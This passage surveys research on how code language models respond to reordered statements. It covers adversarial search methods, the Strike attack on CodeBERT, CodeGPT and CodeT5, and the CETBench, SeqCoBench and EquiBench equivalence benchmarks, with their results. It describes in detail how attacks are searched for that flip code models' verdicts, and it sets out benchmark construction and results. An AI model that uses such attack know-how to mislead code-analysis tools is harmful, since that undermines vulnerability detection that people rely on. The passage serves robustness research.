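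A decision-based search can also start from a failure and work back towards the original. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) does this for text classifiers whose labels rarely respond to small changes. The search starts with a changed text that the classifier already gets wrong, then brings it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. For a program, the tester could shuffle the statements until the model fails, then undo the swaps one at a time, redoing any that the failure depends on. This produces a smaller reordering that still causes the failure, which makes the cause easier to find.

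### Searching eight orders

The five-statement function that computes `spread` has eight valid orders, few enough to compare search methods by hand. Suppose a tester asks a yes-or-no question about the function's result for a non-empty list of numbers. The model is wrong whenever its confidence in the right answer is below 0.5. The confidences in this table are invented, but the last column correctly lists the valid orders reachable from each order by swapping two neighbouring statements.

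| | Order of the first four statements | Confidence in the right answer | One exchange away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n, total, top, mean (the original) | 0.90 | B, C, E |
| B | total, n, top, mean | 0.85 | A, D, F |
| C | n, total, mean, top | 0.70 | A, D |
| D | total, n, mean, top | 0.75 | B, C |
| E | n, top, total, mean | 0.80 | A, G |
| F | total, top, n, mean | 0.65 | B, H |
| G | top, n, total, mean | 0.60 | E, H |
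| H | top, total, n, mean | 0.40 | F, G |

Exhaustive search tests the model on all eight orders, so it is certain to find H, the only one the model gets wrong. It is also the only method that can show that no valid order makes a deterministic model fail. But the number of orders grows quickly, and ten independent statements already have 3,628,800.

In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem by trying every order of the worked examples in a prompt. They gave LLaMA-3-8B two to six examples, which allows up to 720 orders, and tested 100 questions from each of two datasets. They counted a question as successfully attacked if the worst order scored at least 50% below the average over all orders, which happened for over half the questions in one dataset and over 80% in the other. A small network they trained to propose bad orders came close to the result of the exhaustive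 search. The answers were free text scored by overlap with a reference, so the percentages don't carry over to code.

Random sampling takes less computation. A tester who tries three of the seven alternative orders at random has a 3/7 (43%) chance of finding H. The names of search methods can be misleading. For example, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* describes randomly sampling a sequence of changes under the heading "greedy search".

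Greedy search, in the more common sense, takes the best available step each time. Starting from A, it queries the model on B, C and E and moves to C, where the model's confidence is lowest. The only new order next to C is D, where confidence is higher, so the search stops after five queries without finding H. A path from A through E and G to H lowers the confidence at every step, but the search misses it because confidence is lower at C than at E.

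*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that beam search keeps several candidates at once. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one. With a width of two, the search keeps both C and E, then queries the model on D and G, and finds H on its seventh query. Exhaustive search needs only one more query here, but the difference is much larger for longer programs. A block of n statements has at most n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so each greedy step on ten statements takes at most nine queries.

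A search can get from any valid order to any other by swapping neighbouring statements. As long as the current order differs from the target, some neighbouring pair is reversed in the target. Since both orders are valid, neither statement in that pair depends on the other, so the search can swap them. Each swap puts one more pair in the target order, so n statements need at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, or 45 for ten statements. A tester who wants only slightly altered programs can set a smaller maximum. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) sets a similar limit by allowing the attacker k transformations of a program.

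Genetic search keeps a population of candidates, favours those with the best scores and combines pairs of them. One method for text cuts two parents at a point and joins a piece of each, but this doesn't work for reordering statements, because each must appear exactly once. Joining the first half of C to the second half of G gives `n, total, total, mean`, which repeats `total` and loses `top`. A tester can instead keep the first half of C and add the missing statements in the order they have in G. The result is always valid, because the part taken from C contains everything its statements depend on, and G puts the rest in a valid order.

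### How Strike searches

Duan and colleagues call their attack Strike. It asks a language model to propose changes to a program and uses the responses of the model under test to choose among them. The search has four stages: dead code, control structures, statement order and names. Each stage starts from the best variant that the previous one found. The reordering stage works like this:

1. A parser finds runs of declarations, assignments and calls, leaving out loops and conditionals. Strike splits any run longer than ten lines.
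2. The language model OpenChat-3.5 receives each block with an instruction to reorder only mutually independent statements and to preserve every statement exactly. One request returns ten candidates.
3. Strike discards duplicates and candidates that don't parse. It also requires the same statements with the same number of repeats, and keeps statements with "apparent def-use dependencies" in their original order. A def-use dependence links a statement that sets a variable to one that uses the value.
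4. Another network turns each candidate into an embedding. Strike keeps the five candidates whose embeddings are most similar to that of the original block.
5. An adaptive search tries the remaining candidates on the model under test.

The adaptive search starts with a batch of three candidates and ends if one makes the model fail. Otherwise, if the best candidate lowers the score, the search generates new candidates from it. The score is the probability of the right label for classifiers and the BLEU-4 overlap with the reference for summaries. If two batches in a row fail to lower the score, the batch size drops from three to two, and after two more such batches it drops to one. A stage therefore ends after at most twelve consecutive candidates without progress (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1).

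This procedure examines only a small part of the valid orders. A ten-line block can have millions, but OpenChat proposes ten and Strike keeps the five that look most like the original. If none of those five makes the model fail, another valid order still might.

The researchers mainly attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, small models they had trained separately for each task. An attack succeeded if it made a classifier's top label wrong or reduced a summary's BLEU-4 score to zero. The researchers excluded inputs that met either condition before the attack.

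| Task and dataset | Performance before the attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, BigCloneBench | 96.3–96.9% right | 35.50% |
| Vulnerability detection, Juliet | 63.6–65.2% right | 98.54% |
| Summarisation, CodeSearchNet | BLEU-4 of 18.8–20.4 | 73.51% |

Strike had the highest success rate for every combination of task and model. CODA, which also combines structural changes with renaming, had an average success rate of 24.55% on clone detection and 93.32% on vulnerability detection. Strike needed many queries. For CodeBERT, it averaged 906 queries per program on clone detection and 1,505 on vulnerability detection.

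### How much the reordering contributed

Duan and colleagues measured what each part of Strike adds by removing it and rerunning the attack. The table gives attack success averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| Without dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
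| Without changes to control structures | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| Without all three | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| Without renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Removing reordering from the combined attack lowered its success rate by 5.6 points for CodeBERT, 5.3 for CodeGPT and 7.4 for CodeT5. That suggests reordering strengthens the attack, but it doesn't mean that reordering alone would make the models fail on 5 to 7% of the programs.

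The effects of the structural changes depend on one another. For CodeBERT, the drops from removing each of the three changes on its own add up to 22.7 points, but removing all three together causes a drop of only 13.9. The other two models show the same pattern. One possible explanation is that a model gets some programs wrong only when several changes are combined. If a program is misjudged only after one edit adds dead code and another reorders statements, removing either type of edit prevents the error, so the program counts towards both drops.

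Removing reordering also leaves the search with fewer attempts. The researchers could have separated the effect of order from the effect of extra attempts by replacing the reordering stage with an equal number of attempts at another kind of change. Their significance tests compare Strike with rival attacks, not with its reduced versions.

No version of the attack uses reordering alone. The version without renaming combines reordering with dead code and new control structures, and it succeeds 29 to 38% of the time. Reordering alone would probably succeed less often, so that range is a rough upper limit. The results are averaged across tasks, so it isn't clear whether reordering helped the attack most on clone detection, vulnerability detection or code summarization.

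### Whether the found programs still behave the same

Before counting a success, Duan and colleagues ran static checks on the final program, without executing it. For reordering, 97.91% of cases passed, 0.96% failed and 1.13% remained unverified. The pass rate was lower for changes to control structures (92.64%) and higher for dead-code insertions (98.72%) and renamings (99.58%).

Like the filter in the search, the reordering audit checks that a candidate has the same statements as the original program and keeps apparent def-use dependencies in order. It can find candidates that break these rules, but not dependencies that the rules leave out.

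Antidependences, in which a statement uses a variable that a later statement assigns, may be one such gap. In `y = x + 1; x = 5;`, swapping the statements changes `y`. A filter that checks only for an assignment followed by a use of its value would allow the swap. A filter that preserves the order of any two statements where one assigns a variable and the other uses it would reject the swap. Duan and colleagues' description fits either filter. Neither filter would stop a swap of `x = 5;` and `x = 7;`, because neither statement uses `x`.

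Effects that happen inside function calls are harder to catch. Take these two lines of C:

```c
free(data);
puts(data);
```

The code releases a block of memory and then prints from it, a weakness called use after free. Swapping the two lines makes the code safe, because it then prints before releasing the memory. Neither line assigns a new value to the variable `data`, so a filter based on assignments would allow the swap. A detector that correctly changes its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" would then count as successfully attacked.

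OpenChat's instructions allow it to move only independent statements, which gives some protection against changing the program's behavior. Strike's filter is also stricter than a check of the statements alone. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 reorders independent statements, and the researchers check the result by parsing both programs and comparing their statements. If that comparison ignores order, it won't detect a reordering that breaks a dependence between statements.

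For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also ran the programs. Juliet is a suite of test programs with labelled weaknesses. *Beyond True or False* (2026) explains that Juliet's self-contained programs are easy to compile automatically and easy for people to check. Real vulnerabilities often involve chains of function calls, where an automatic edit can accidentally change the weakness.

Duan and colleagues put each altered function back into its source file, then compiled and ran both versions. An altered vulnerable program had to trigger the same kind of runtime failure as the original, and an altered safe program had to finish normally with the same output as the original. This check would catch the `free` and `puts` swap if the tools monitoring the run detect use after free.

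About 88% of the eligible programs gave a usable result. For these programs, 98.39–98.78% of the variants kept the original verdict, depending on the model under attack. Counting only attacks that kept the verdict lowered the success rate slightly, from 97.83–98.82% to 96.35–97.62%. Invalid variants therefore can't explain most of the attack's success on the programs that ran.

The check is weaker evidence about reordering alone, because it covers all four kinds of change together. If only one variant in ten contained reordered statements, and all the bad variants were among them, an overall failure rate of 1.4% would mean a rate of 14% among the reordered programs. For vulnerable programs, the check also accepts different output as long as the same kind of failure occurs. Clone detection and summarisation had no execution check.

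### What the attacked models could do beforehand

The vulnerability detectors were right only about 64% of the time before any attack, so many of the right answers that Strike overturned may have been correct by chance. The attack succeeded on 99.23% of the vulnerable functions that CodeBERT had labelled correctly and 98.50% of the safe ones. Running the same search on the detector's wrong answers would be a useful comparison. If nearly all of those labels became correct, the attack would mainly show that the detector's labels are easy to change in either direction.

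The figures that Duan and colleagues report for Juliet may instead describe Devign, the dataset that Hort and colleagues used. They list 21,854 functions for training, 2,732 for validation and 2,732 for testing, which add up to 27,318, exactly the size of Devign. CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% is also identical to the figure that Yang and colleagues reported for their vulnerability detector. If the figures do describe Devign, it is unclear how the researchers matched the functions to Juliet's source files for the execution check. Until someone resolves this, the vulnerability results are weaker evidence than the clone results, where the models were right about 96.5% of the time and Strike still changed a third of their right answers.

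Duan and colleagues also tried two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but only on vulnerability detection. Qwen was right 61.86% of the time before the attack, and Strike changed 99.96% of those right answers to wrong ones. Both models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots, so these results can't show how often a search would succeed against them. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* found that GPT-5.2 also became less accurate after program changes that preserved meaning, even though no search was used to choose the changes.

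### How repeated tries inflate the failure rate

The more orders a search tries, the more likely it is that a random error will look like an effect of order. If a chatbot makes independent random errors in 5% of runs, whatever the order of the statements, a search that tries 20 orders of each program will get at least one wrong answer on about 64% of programs (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Asking several times about each order reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the tester asks the same chatbot ten times about each of the 20 orders and picks the one with the fewest right answers. The chance that at least one order scores 8 out of 10 or lower is 84%. If one does, the chosen order will seem to lower accuracy to 80% or less, although the chatbot's true accuracy is 95% on every order. A greedy search can make the same mistake at each step, because it moves towards the order with the lowest score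 even when that score is low only by chance.

Trying more versions of a task produces more failures, even when the model's output doesn't vary between runs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested CodeGen-16B-mono, a model that writes code, on between one and ten altered versions of each task and scored it by the worst result. The measured drop in performance grew with the number of versions. The model always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't have caused this. The study recommends five versions as a balance between the computation required and the strength of the test.

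The attack success rate depends on how many orders the tester tries for each program. If the model fails on one of a program's eight orders, an exhaustive search counts that program as a successful attack, although a randomly chosen order would cause a failure only 12.5% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates are comparable only if they measure comparable quantities, which rules out comparing the best of many tries with a single try.

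When the search finds an order that seems to cause a failure, the tester should run that order several more times and judge it only by the new answers, since the first failure may have been random. If the chatbot with 5% random errors gets ten new runs on an order that makes no difference, it will give three or more wrong answers only about 1% of the time. If the order passes the new runs, the search should continue, because it may have stopped at a random error before reaching an order that reliably causes failure.

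*Order Matters* (2025) separates search from confirmation in this way, although it looks for a good order rather than a bad one. It tries 128 orders of the worked examples in a prompt, chooses the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, and then measures that order's accuracy on 500 test questions not used in the search.

The tester should also give the original program as many tries as the search used. Suppose the search finds a wrong answer for 80 of 100 programs, and 20 runs of each unmodified original produce at least one wrong answer for 64. Subtracting one from the other suggests that order caused failures in 16 programs, but this is too low, because noise would also have produced wrong answers for many of the programs with a bad order. Let s be the share of programs with an order that always causes failure, and suppose the search always finds a wrong answer for them. The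 other programs show only noise, so

s + (1 − s) × 0.64 = 0.80,

which gives s ≈ 0.44. Fresh runs of the found orders can show which programs those are.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running an evaluation about ten times or more on fixed inputs to measure how much the results vary on their own. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared this variation with the effect of changing a prompt while preserving its meaning. The typical spread from changing the prompt was 11 to 58 times as large as the spread from rerunning it. They didn't test statement order, but their result suggests that noise may not account for most of the failures a search finds. A search can still turn a small amount of noise into a high success rate, so the tester has to measure the noise for the model and settings in use.

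Classifiers normally give the same label each time they receive the same text, so random variation in their answers is unlikely to affect Strike's results for them. OpenChat's proposals can vary, however, and the researchers ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

### Training on the programs that a search finds

Duan and colleagues also used the variants as training data. They split each test set into two parts and attacked the programs in the first. For each program they kept a successful variant or, if the attack had failed, the variant that lowered the score most. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the original training data plus these variants, and tested them on a fixed set of successful attacks from the second part. Because every attack in this set succeeded, an attacked classifier gets every program in it wrong.

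After fine-tuning on Strike's variants, the vulnerability detectors were right on an average of 68.62% of Strike's successful attacks. The average was 55.36% after fine-tuning on CODA's variants and 50.84% after fine-tuning on variants from ALERT, a renaming attack. All three sets of training variants came from the same programs, so extra exposure to those programs can't explain the difference. But Strike's training variants had an advantage because the test variants also came from Strike.

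After fine-tuning, clone detectors reached about 90% on Strike's variants. Summarisation improved less, with BLEU-4 rising from zero to about 10–12, compared with about 20 on unmodified programs. Fine-tuning didn't noticeably reduce performance on unmodified programs in any of the three tasks.

These gains don't show that the fine-tuned models would withstand a new attack, because Duan and colleagues tested them on a fixed set of variants that a search had already found. Running Strike again on the fine-tuned models would show whether a new search can find their remaining weaknesses. The training variants also mixed all four kinds of change, so the improvement could come from learning to ignore dead code or unfamiliar names. To measure what reordering contributed, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on reordered programs alone, then search again for orders that it gets wrong.

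## Experiments that mix harmless and harmful reorderings

The random tests and searches described so far used only reorderings that the researchers intended to be harmless. A model that ignores the order of lines would pass all of them, because its answers would never change after a reordering, but it couldn't follow any program in which order matters. To detect such a model, a tester also needs harmful reorderings, which break a dependence and change what the program does.

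Take two pairs of lines, each from the body of a loop:

```python
total += x
count += 1
```

```python
prev = cur
cur = nxt
```

Swapping the first two lines changes nothing, because neither line uses the variable that the other updates. Swapping the second two looks much the same as text, but it changes the value of `prev`. If `prev`, `cur` and `nxt` hold 1, 2 and 3, the original order leaves `prev` at 2, while the swapped order first sets `cur` to 3 and then copies that 3 into `prev`.

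If the tester asks for the final value of `prev`, the right answers for the two versions are 2 and 3, so a model that ignores order must get at least one of them wrong. If the tester asks whether the two versions behave alike, a model that always answers "equivalent" scores 100% on harmless exchanges and 0% on harmful ones. It would score 90% overall on a test with nine harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so the tester should report the two scores separately.

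They can also be combined. Let h be the share of harmless exchanges that a model calls equivalent, and b the share of harmful ones that it calls non-equivalent. A model that answers "equivalent" with a fixed probability q, whatever the programs, has h = q and b = 1 − q on average. The score

d = h + b − 1

is therefore about 0 for any such model, and 1 for a model that is always right.

### How CETBench builds its pairs

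*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* introduced CETBench, a benchmark that pairs harmless edits with harmful ones. Its programs are Python solutions that people submitted to programming contests, and the main test set draws on eight beginner-level problems. The generator works like this:

1. Pick two programs. They can be identical, two different correct solutions to one problem, a correct and an incorrect solution to one problem, or correct solutions to different problems.
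2. Choose a number of edits from one to five.
3. Decide at random whether every edit should preserve behaviour. If not, choose how many should break it, with a minimum of one.
4. Apply each preserving edit to either program at random, then apply all the breaking edits to one of the two.

The researchers used seven types of edit and ran the edited programs on the contest's tests. They kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed every test, and a breaking edit only if the program failed at least one.

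| Type | Preserving variant | Breaking variant |
|---|---|---|
| If-else swapping | Negate the condition and exchange the branches | Negate the condition only |
| Loop conversion | Turn a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop | Do the same with an error, such as a wrong starting value |
| Condition flipping | `a < b` becomes `not (a >= b)` | `a < b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Variable renaming | Rename every occurrence | Give one occurrence a different name from the rest |
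| Boolean inversion | Invert a true-or-false variable and all its later uses | Invert its first value only |
| Statement reordering | Exchange two data-independent statements | Exchange two data-dependent statements |
| Expression reformatting | Store part of an expression in a temporary variable | Do the same but use the wrong operands or operator |

Statement reordering is the only transformation that moves code without rewriting it. In the paper's example of a harmful reordering, `print(2 * a)` moves above `a = 5`, so Python stops with an error. A model can spot this without working out any values, by noticing that the program uses `a` before defining it. Swapping `prev = cur` and `cur = nxt` is also harmful but leaves no such clue. The published results don't separate these two kinds.

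Validation rejected about 2% of the attempted harmless reorderings and 9% of the harmful ones. The rejected harmful programs most likely still passed every test, either because the broken dependence made no difference or because the tests were too weak to reveal it. Without the test runs, about 9% of the harmful reorderings might have had the wrong label.

### Results for pairs that began identical

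The pairs that started as two copies of one program give the clearest results. When a pair starts as two different solutions, a model may call them non-equivalent because the algorithms look different, and a harmful edit then makes that wrong answer right. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o correctly judged 47.5% of the harmfully edited pairs that had started as different correct solutions. For 39% of those right answers, it had also called the unedited pair non-equivalent.

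Each model judged 200 pairs of initially identical programs after edits that preserved behavior and 200 after edits that changed it. Before the edits, every model had called at least 99% of these pairs equivalent. The table shows how often each model was right after the edits, first when it answered only yes or no and then when it reasoned step by step.

| Model | Harmless edits | Harmful edits | Harmless, step by step | Harmful, step by step |
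|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 0.2% | 94.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 85.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 99.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 99.5% | 93.0% |

A test with only harmless edits and yes-or-no answers would have ranked DeepSeek-Coder first and GPT-5.1 last. With both kinds of edit, d is about 0 for DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, 0.29 for Qwen, 0.78 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for GPT-5.1 and 0.89 for GPT-5-nano. DeepSeek-Coder also called about 98% of correct solutions to different problems equivalent, so its near-perfect score on harmless edits isn't evidence either way about whether it understood them.

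Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-5.1's false alarms on harmless edits from 19 pairs to 1, but it still missed 14 of the 200 harmful ones. GPT-4o did worse on harmful edits when it reasoned. In one failure, the program used the variables `c` and `d` to count runs of 1s and runs of 2s. The edited version swapped the two updates inside the loop, so each run increased the wrong counter. GPT-4o wrote that the only difference was a harmless rewrite of `a == 1` elsewhere in the program, and called the programs equivalent.

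GPT-4o also made the opposite error of treating equivalent programs as different. In one pair, an edit had reversed a condition and swapped its branches, so the behaviour was the same. GPT-4o described each program correctly but then wrote that the two print −1 under opposite conditions.

Describing the seven types of edit in the prompt, with examples, didn't reliably help the models. GPT-4o's score on harmful edits fell from 81% to 58% when the prompt included them. The models may have missed harmful edits partly because the prompt asked whether the programs "solve the same problem", and a program with a small bug is still an attempt at the same problem. However, the prompt also defined the phrase as producing identical outputs for any input.

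These figures come from single runs. For the three small models, the researchers also took a majority vote over five answers per pair. This barely changed the results, so random variation doesn't explain those models' failures. The researchers report no such check for GPT-5.1, so some of its 14 misses could be due to random variation.

### Statement reordering on its own

The results above mix all seven types of edit, so they don't measure how well models handle reordering alone. If every type were equally likely and always possible, only 1 pair in 35 would contain just a single reordering, or about 6 of the 200 in each group. About a quarter of the harmful pairs would contain a harmful reordering, often alongside other breaking edits. A model needs to notice only one breaking edit to give the right verdict, and inconsistent renaming seems to be fairly easy to notice. On a test set without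 renaming, GPT-4o judged 75.5% of the harmful pairs correctly, compared with 81.0% when renaming was included, and GPT-5.1 judged 90.5% correctly, compared with 93.0%.

The researchers also built separate test sets for five of the seven types, including statement reordering. On pairs of programs that began identical, Qwen correctly judged 100% of the harmless reorderings but only 25.5% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-Coder scored 100% and 0%, respectively. Qwen scored between 20.0% and 30.5% on the other four types of breaking edits, so it missed harmful reorderings about as often as other small bugs.

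The corresponding figures for Mistral and GPT-4o aren't usable, because Mistral's row for reordering repeats Qwen's and GPT-4o's repeats the results from a set of harder problems. GPT-4o's averages don't match the repeated figures, so they may be genuine. The averages cover all four kinds of starting pair and give equivalent and non-equivalent pairs equal weight. By this measure, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.8% after statement reordering and from 87.7% to 74.6% after boolean inversion. Qwen's fell by 4 and 12 points, respectively. Reordering was therefore one of the milder edits on average, although Qwen missed most of the harmful cases. The paper has no separate reordering results for the GPT-5 models.

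### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned the three small models on pairs from 40 other contest problems, using unedited pairs, edited pairs or an equal mixture of the two. Each table cell gives the share of correct verdicts on harmless edits, followed by the share on harmful edits, for pairs that were identical before editing.

| Model | Before training | Unedited pairs | Edited pairs | Mixture |
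|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 99.5% / 0.0% | 99.0% / 0.0% | 83.2% / 91.1% | 91.4% / 89.0% |
| Mistral | 98.0% / 0.2% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 70.5% / 76.0% | 87.5% / 77.0% |
| Qwen | 98.0% / 30.5% | 96.5% / 76.0% | 93.0% / 87.0% | 96.5% / 82.7% |

The mixture raised d from about 0 to 0.80 for DeepSeek-Coder, so these models can learn to tell most harmful edits from harmless ones. Qwen and Mistral also improved greatly without being trained on any edited pairs. Their training set included correct solutions paired with incorrect ones, which may have taught them to look for bugs.

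A model can score higher on edited pairs without having learned to compare behaviour. After training on edited pairs alone, Mistral recognised only 42 to 45% of unedited identical pairs as equivalent, whereas a model that worked out what each program does would recognise all of them.

The gains carried over to harder problems and to pairs written in two languages. On the hardest problems, Qwen's average accuracy on edited pairs rose from 66.6% to 75.6% with the mixture. But the test pairs contained the same types of edit as the training pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that it's unclear whether the models would handle new types. They also don't report results for statement reordering alone after fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much the models improved on that.

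### Operand swaps in SeqCoBench

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) tests models on types of edit left out of training. Its benchmark, SeqCoBench, makes one change at a time to short Python functions. The only reordering is an operand swap, such as `a > b` to `b < a`, which also reverses the operator. The edits that change behavior replace an operator or a value, or substitute an unrelated function, so none of them reorders statements.

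Changing `a > b` to `a < b` is a breaking edit that works as a control for the operand swap, which changes `a > b` to `b < a`. The broken version gives the same result as `b > a`, where the operands are exchanged but the operator isn't reversed. A model that understands the comparison should accept `b < a` as equivalent to the original and reject `a < b`.

Maveli and colleagues call the operand swap the hardest of their behavior-preserving edits, but their ranking seems to include measures of text similarity as well as language models' verdicts. The eight language models they prompted directly scored lower on average on rewritten loops (14.3) than on operand swaps (15.8), so the evidence that operand swaps are especially hard is weak.

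They then fine-tuned two models, leaving out one type of edit each time and testing on it. With the method that worked best on edits that preserve behavior, Llama 2 7B scored 91.5 on operand swaps, up from 21.6. It scored only 3.2 on changed comparison operators but 98.7 on unrelated functions, as one would expect from a model that accepts similar texts and rejects dissimilar ones. The scores depend on how the model's confidence is distributed and aren't percentages of right answers, so they support this explanation without proving it. The researchers say they didn't compile or run the altered functions, so some labels may be wrong.

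*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured the plain accuracy of nine models on 500 SeqCoBench pairs, half of them equivalent. OpenAI's o4-mini judged about 97% of the pairs correctly, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B about 89%. Mistral 7B scored 50%, which it could have achieved by giving the same answer every time. Yet in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, the same version of Mistral correctly judged about 98% of SeqCoBench's equivalent pairs and 81% of its non-equivalent ones. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the gap. If so, a model's tendency to answer "equivalent" depends partly on the prompt.

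### Are these edits too easy?

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, object that edits to single statements, such as operand swaps, demand little reasoning about what a program does. Their benchmark has 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs:

- C programs with unused code removed, or with code removed that the program needs
- programs for graphics processors whose loops and use of memory a compiler has rearranged
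- short assembly programs that an automatic optimiser has rewritten
- Python contest solutions with renamed variables
- Python contest solutions that use different algorithms
- Python contest solutions with both kinds of difference

EquiBench's graphics programs include reordered loops, but the non-equivalent pairs in that category come from unrelated programs, so EquiBench has no harmful reorderings to match the harmless ones.

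Across 17 models, average accuracy was 76.4% for renamed variables but only 52.4% for graphics programs, where guessing would give 50%. The best model overall, o3-mini, correctly classified 90.5% of the non-equivalent graphics pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It usually called heavily rearranged programs different, whereas the small models in CETBench called lightly edited programs the same. Both patterns are consistent with models judging programs by how similar their text looks.

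Easy programs may not separate strong models, but failures on them are informative because the program's difficulty can't explain them. Qwen failed on three quarters of the harmful reorderings in beginner-level programs, which is better evidence about its grasp of order than a failure on a rearranged graphics program would be.

This reply is weaker for newer models. GPT-5.1 correctly judged 93% of CETBench's harmful pairs that started as identical programs, and o4-mini made errors on only 3% of the SeqCoBench sample. Testers need to repeat runs before they can treat such rare failures as real. Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times and found that it gave inconsistent verdicts on 18% of them. Those pairs came from independently written contest solutions, so the rate may be lower for near-identical programs.

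Models still make errors on harder tests. From the same 900 pairs, Sun and colleagues took 81 that o4-mini had misjudged in at least two of three runs and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, asking for step-by-step reasoning. All three models were wrong on 24 of them. This isn't a failure rate for the newer models, because the researchers chose the pairs for o4-mini's errors. The result also doesn't show the effect of reordering alone, because no pair differs only in the order of its code.

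Wei and colleagues also tried a harder edit that affects the order of execution. In one graphics program, many threads copy data into shared memory, wait for each other at a barrier, and then use the data. Without the barrier, a fast thread may read a value before another thread has written it. o3-mini correctly judged the original program equivalent to a simpler version, but it gave the same answer after the researchers removed either of the program's two barriers. It corrected both answers when the researchers hinted that synchronisation was missing. The result comes from one program and a model from early 2025, but similar harmful edits could test newer models for which exchanged assignments have become too easy.

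### What an equivalence verdict can show

As Wei and colleagues point out, equivalence judging has the advantage over output prediction that the model has to consider all possible inputs instead of only one. But a model can often reach the right verdict by comparing the text of the two programs, without working out what either does.

The simplest shortcut is to judge programs equivalent because they look similar. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to answer "equivalent" when two programs had more similar text and structure, even after controlling for whether they really were equivalent. Actual equivalence had a much stronger effect, so similarity was only part of how the model decided. A harmful reordering is a severe test of this shortcut because the two versions contain exactly the same statements.

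A better shortcut is to find the lines that moved and check their variable names for a data dependence. This rule gives the right verdict on both exchanges at the start of this section, although it never involves working out a value. A model that follows it knows something real about programs, but not necessarily what they compute. Two more exchanges can expose the rule:

| Lines exchanged | Do the names suggest a dependence? | Does behaviour change? |
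|---|---|---|
| `total += x` and `count += 1` | No | No |
| `prev = cur` and `cur = nxt` | Yes | Yes |
| `count += 2` and `count += 3` | Yes | No |
| `a[0] = 7` and `total = b[0] + 1`, where `a` and `b` are the same list | No | Yes |

The rule gives the wrong answer on the last two rows, and a model that always answers "equivalent" is right only on the first and third. Getting all four right requires knowing that integer additions can be done in either order and that two names can refer to the same list.

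A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* examines models' explanations for pairs that began as different solutions and then received a harmful edit. In many cases the model correctly answered "not equivalent" but blamed the harmless difference between the algorithms and overlooked the edit.

A tester can guard against this by asking the model for an input on which the two programs differ, then running both programs on it. If the reordering swaps `prev = cur` and `cur = nxt`, any input that gives `cur` and `nxt` different values works, as long as the program later prints `prev`. No single input can confirm an "equivalent" verdict, but the tester can ask what each version prints for several inputs. If the model gives the right output for the original, the harmless reordering and the harmful one, it can't have ignored order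 or relied only on how similar the texts look.

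## Experiments on the order of functions in long inputs and repositories

Swapping two neighbouring lines moves each by only a few tokens, but moving a whole function can change the input far more without changing the program's behaviour. In a Java class with 60 methods of about 100 tokens each, for example, swapping the first and last methods moves each by about 5,900 tokens. Python functions can move almost as freely, as long as anything used while the file loads is defined first.

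The order of function definitions is a good test of whether a model's answer depends on where the relevant code appears. Programmers already vary this order, as some put the main function first and others start with the helpers. A random order is still unusual, because it separates functions that belong together.

### The faulty method first or last

*The Impact of Input Order Bias on Large Language Models* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, first posted in December 2024) tested how well GPT-4o mini could find 501 real faults from 13 Java projects. GPT-4o mini was a small OpenAI model from that year, so the results are not a guide to current models. For each fault, the prompt contained a failing test, a trace of the calls that led to the failure, and a list of the methods the test had run. The model had to rank the ten most suspicious methods.

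Such a list isn't a program, so changing its order can't affect how anything runs. The right answer also stays the same in every order, because the model names a method instead of giving a line number.

The best order put the faulty methods first and arranged the others according to which method calls which. The worst order was the exact reverse. The researchers used Kendall's tau to describe orders in between. For a list of n methods, let C be the number of pairs that stand in the same relative order as in the best list, and D the number that stand the other way round. Then

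τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The best order has τ = 1 and its reverse has τ = −1. At τ = 0.5, a quarter of the pairs are in the opposite order from the best one.

| Order of the list | Faulty method ranked first | Faulty method in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty methods first (τ = 1) | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Partly rearranged (τ = 0.5) | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Random (τ = 0) | about 19–21% | about 33% |
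| Reversed (τ = −1) | 19.4% | 26.3% |

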